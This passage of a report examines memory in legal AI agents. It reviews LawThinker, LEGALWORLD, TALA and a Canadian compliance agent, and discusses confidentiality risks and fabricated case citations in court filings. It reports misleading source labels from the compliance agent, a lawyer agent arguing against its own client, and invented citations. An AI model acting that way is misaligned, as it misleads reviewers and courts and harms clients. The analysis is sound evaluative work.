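|---|---|---|---|
| Citator | Later decisions and how they treated the case | Links between cases, labelled by treatment and point of law | That the case supports the lawyer's argument |
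| Chain of custody | Each person who held the item and each handover | A log of every tool and model that handled a file, with a hash of the original | That the contents are true |

An AI agent rewrites the material it handles, so its chain of custody needs a record that an evidence room's does not. If the agent summarizes an email, the summary has a different hash from the original. The log has to link the two, or a lawyer can't use it to trace the summary back to the email.

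US courts often admit evidence with a small gap in its chain of custody but give it less weight. Similarly, an agent could show the lawyer a note with an incomplete history, point out which step is missing, and keep the note out of a filing until someone has found the original.

### Checking the law before storing it

Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *LawThinker*, describe an agent for Chinese law that checks each legal source as soon as it retrieves it. In one of their examples, a user asks whether someone can reclaim child support after learning that they aren't the child's parent. A model answering directly said yes and cited Article 985 of the Civil Code, because it matched the words "unjust enrichment". The answer was right, but Article 985 didn't apply, and the correct basis was Article 122. If an agent saved that answer, the wrong article could end up in a later court document.

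LawThinker handles each search in four steps:

1. The agent searches for statutes, criminal charges, similar cases or court procedures.
2. Fixed code passes the result to a checker, whether or not the agent asks for a check.
3. The checker tests whether the source is accurate, whether it fits the facts and whether the agent is following the right procedure.
4. The agent reads the checker's report and decides whether to use the source, revise its reasoning or search again.

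The accuracy check is the strongest because it fetches the official text of the cited article from a database. A language model still judges whether the article fits the facts. The checker runs on the same model as the agent, with separate instructions, so the two may share misunderstandings.

The agent keeps two memories. One holds legal knowledge, such as articles and precedents, which the checker examines before saving. The other holds the case context, including the parties, the disputed issues, the evidence and the stage of the trial. The main agent writes the case context itself, and Yang and colleagues describe no similar check for it, so a client's allegation could be stored as fact.

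None of the checking tools tests whether a later court has overruled a precedent. That matters less in China, where earlier judgments generally don't bind other courts, but an American version would need a citator at this step.

Yang and colleagues tested LawThinker on J1-EVAL, a set of 508 simulated legal situations. The table compares LawThinker with its underlying model, Qwen3-32B, and with Search-o1, an agent that had the same search tools but no separate checker.

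| Measure | Model alone | Search-o1 | LawThinker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal consultation | 47.4 | 48.4 | 52.4 |
| Format of defense documents | 30.8 | 42.7 | 81.4 |
| Following civil court procedure | 42.5 | 40.6 | 50.3 |
| Citing the right law in civil trials | 17.3 | 21.2 | 23.2 |
| Citing the right law in criminal trials | 33.9 | 39.5 | 40.4 |

Averaged over the six kinds of task, LawThinker scored 61 and the model alone scored 49, the 24% improvement that Yang and colleagues report. Nearly half of that gain came from documents that had the required sections in the right order. LawThinker led Search-o1 by at most two points on citing the right law, although preventing wrong citations was a main purpose of the checker.

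Removing the checker lowered performance in all six kinds of task, especially answering legal questions and running criminal trials. Removing both memories did the most damage in drafting and trials, where the agent needs facts from many earlier turns. Because the test removed them together, it doesn't show whether storing law and case facts separately affected performance.

### An evidence ledger for each side

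*LEGALWORLD* (Zuo, Yue and colleagues, 2026) focuses more on the facts of the case. It draws on 75,309 real disputes to simulate Chinese civil lawsuits from the first meeting with a lawyer to the judgment on appeal. One simulated lawsuit uses about 500,000 tokens, so the lawyer agent needs notes that last from stage to stage.

Its instructions for writing memory come close to the separation that the ferry case needs. The lawyer must distinguish confirmed facts from allegations. The evidence ledger must show where each item came from and whether the other side disputes or admits it. The lawyer may record the client's goals and lowest acceptable settlement only if the client has stated them.

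A published example shows how hard this is to follow. A client paid 10 million yuan into a property project in 2012 and got 2 million back in 2018. The bank transfer record labels the payment a loan, but the contract gives the client a 20% share of the project. The lawyer's memory correctly lists the nature of the payment as disputed. But it also lists as "confirmed" that the client took no part in running the project, although the case hadn't been filed yet, so no court had found this and the other side hadn't had a chance to dispute it in court. The excerpt's evidence list states what each document "proves" but doesn't mark any of them as disputed or admitted.

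A more precise ledger would replace "confirmed" with the person who accepted the fact:

| Statement | Source | Status before filing |
|---|---|---|
| The transfer note describes the payment as a loan | Bank record | Document in hand; no response yet from the other side |
| The client took no part in running the project | Client | Allegation |
| The payment was really a loan | Lawyer | Legal argument |

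The client has a separate memory, which holds their understanding of the case, their goals and their settlement limit. Before each turn, software removes any information the agent's role isn't allowed to see. Each lawyer can read only their own memory, and the judge can't see what either side would accept.

Zuo and colleagues tested how much an early mistake affects later stages, though they didn't test the system without its memory. They changed the lawyer's written claim or defense, updated the related memory to match, and ran the trial again. Better documents raised the lawyer's score in the first trial from 55 to 63, while documents with key parts deleted or reversed lowered it to 28. The drop shows that later stages won't necessarily repair a bad record. It doesn't measure the effect of one wrong note, because the changes were severe and affected the document as well as the memory.

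### Learning from other clients' cases

Lawyers also learn from earlier cases. *Test-Time Agent Evolution for Long-Horizon Legal Reasoning* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes TALA, a system designed to give an agent the same ability. After each case, a language model writes a short lesson about which searches and actions worked. In a new case, TALA retrieves the most similar lessons, provided their cosine similarity is at least 0.5, and the model adapts them to the current facts. When the store is full, the model merges the two most similar lessons. A second component checks each action against a list of rules for the agent's role.

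Across five models, removing the memory component lowered scores by an average of 17.5 points on J1-EVAL and 13.0 on LegalWorld. Chen and colleagues also ran LawThinker on LegalWorld. These are the results with Qwen3-32B:

| Skill | Model alone | LawThinker | TALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organizing evidence in documents | 49.5 | 51.4 | 77.2 |
| Keeping to the client's position in court | 59.3 | 34.8 | 69.4 |
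| Using evidence in court | 47.7 | 26.9 | 57.2 |
| Legal reasoning in court | 52.5 | 32.7 | 60.0 |

LawThinker did much worse than the plain model in court. Chen and colleagues don't explain the drop, and they were testing a rival to their own system. Still, the result suggests that LawThinker's gains on J1-EVAL don't carry over to every legal task.

In one example, a lawyer agent argued that the court had been right to reject its own client's claim for a shipping loss. The memory component recovered the evidence of an 80,000-yuan payment, but the agent still made the same argument. The agent also needed the rules for its role, so a legal memory should probably record which side each piece of evidence helps.

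TALA's judgments about its own work were also unreliable. On one kind of task, a separate judging model found errors in about 33% of the memory component's judgments and 40% of the rule checker's. An agent that wrongly judges a lesson useful can repeat the mistake in the next client's case.

### Keeping clients apart

A shared store of lessons is a risk to confidentiality. TALA is meant to save general advice without the facts of each case, but it relies on a language model to leave them out. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether a client's secrets remain in the lessons.

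Similarity search makes the risk worse because the closest match to one ferry company's case is likely to be another ferry company's case, and those are the two clients whose secrets the firm most needs to keep apart. Merging similar lessons could combine both clients' information in one record. If either client later asked the firm to delete its data, the firm would need derivation links to find that record.

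The simplest protection is a separate store for each matter, as law firms call a piece of work for a client. Software should choose the store before the similarity search begins, much as MedGraph searches only one patient's facts. A firm could still keep a shared store of lessons if a lawyer removes the confidential details before anything goes into it.

*An LLM-Based Agent for Legal Compliance Assessment* (Alaoui Ismaili and Dessureault, 2026) describes a Canadian agent that avoids this risk by keeping no memory between cases. It scores each text for compliance with 13 legal documents, including Canadian and Quebec laws, city rules and international treaties. If the score is too low, it rewrites the text up to three times, then refers it to a person. It doesn't save the referral or the person's decision, so it can't learn from a correction. Alaoui Ismaili and Dessureault suggest storing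 reviewers' decisions in future.

The agent writes one summary of the law and uses it for every text. The summary is based on only three of the 847 passages in the agent's legal database, so it can easily omit the relevant rule. If the law changes, the summary remains outdated until someone restarts the agent with updated documents.

Its record of sources is misleading too. After the agent scores a text, it searches for three relevant passages and uses them to write a label that lists its sources. The scoring step did not use those passages, so a reviewer could look up every source on the label and still not learn what the score was based on.

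The agent classified all 15 test texts correctly, but most of the bad ones were blatant, such as a ban on exporting essential medicines to civilians. Alaoui Ismaili and Dessureault calculate that a perfect score on so few texts is compatible with a true accuracy of 80%. They also didn't test the agent without its legal summary, so the model may not have needed it.

Many lawyers don't use a specialized agent. Hicks cites an industry survey in which most legal professionals used general-purpose AI tools at work. If a lawyer discusses two clients in the same account with memory turned on, details of both can end up in one memory. A firm may have trouble checking whether this has happened, since Anthropic, for example, doesn't let the owners of company accounts view members' memories.

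Before using any assistant with memory, a firm should find out whether it has a separate store for each matter, who can inspect and delete the notes, and whether it logs what it retrieves. The firm could also test the assistant by planting a false settlement figure in one client's file and asking for advice on a similar case. No test of this kind is reported for any of the four legal systems described here.

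### Invented citations in court

The best-documented legal AI failures are court filings that cite cases that don't exist. The researcher Damien Charlotin had identified 2,334 cases involving AI-generated falsehoods by late November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people representing themselves, but Hicks reports more than 800 involve licensed lawyers. A separate British tracker, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October.

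The number of cases seems to be falling. Charlotin counted 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline mainly to better models and tools, and doesn't consider the total large.

The fall may be smaller than it looks, because cases can enter the database late. The database held 690 cases in mid-December 2025, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). It now holds 944 cases from before 2026. Some of the extra 254 may date from late December, but Charlotin probably added many of them months after the decisions.

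The database also misses false citations that nobody noticed. As Charlotin explains in *AI Hallucination Cases*, it generally includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material.

In 2023, Judge Kevin Castel sanctioned two New York lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. Appeals courts now quote his reminder that a fake opinion is not existing law. Florida's court rules now require filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). The library also cites a 2025 article that found error rates of 17% to 33% in legal research tools that search a database before answering. Those tools are now old, but the result shows that retrieving real documents doesn't by itself prevent false claims.

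In most of these cases, a model invented something and nobody checked it before filing. They show how much harm an unverified claim can do, but they aren't evidence that memory failed, because the same error can happen in a single chat with no stored memory.

Memory could still spread such an error. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware case in which a lawyer admitted using AI without verifying the citations and filed a corrected brief. The correction removed the quotation marks from invented quotations but left the false descriptions of the cases. An agent that saved this brief as "corrected" could reuse the same false statements for another client, with a label that makes them look reliable.

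If that happened, Charlotin's database would show only another false citation. As with medical incidents, only the firm's logs could show whether memory contributed.
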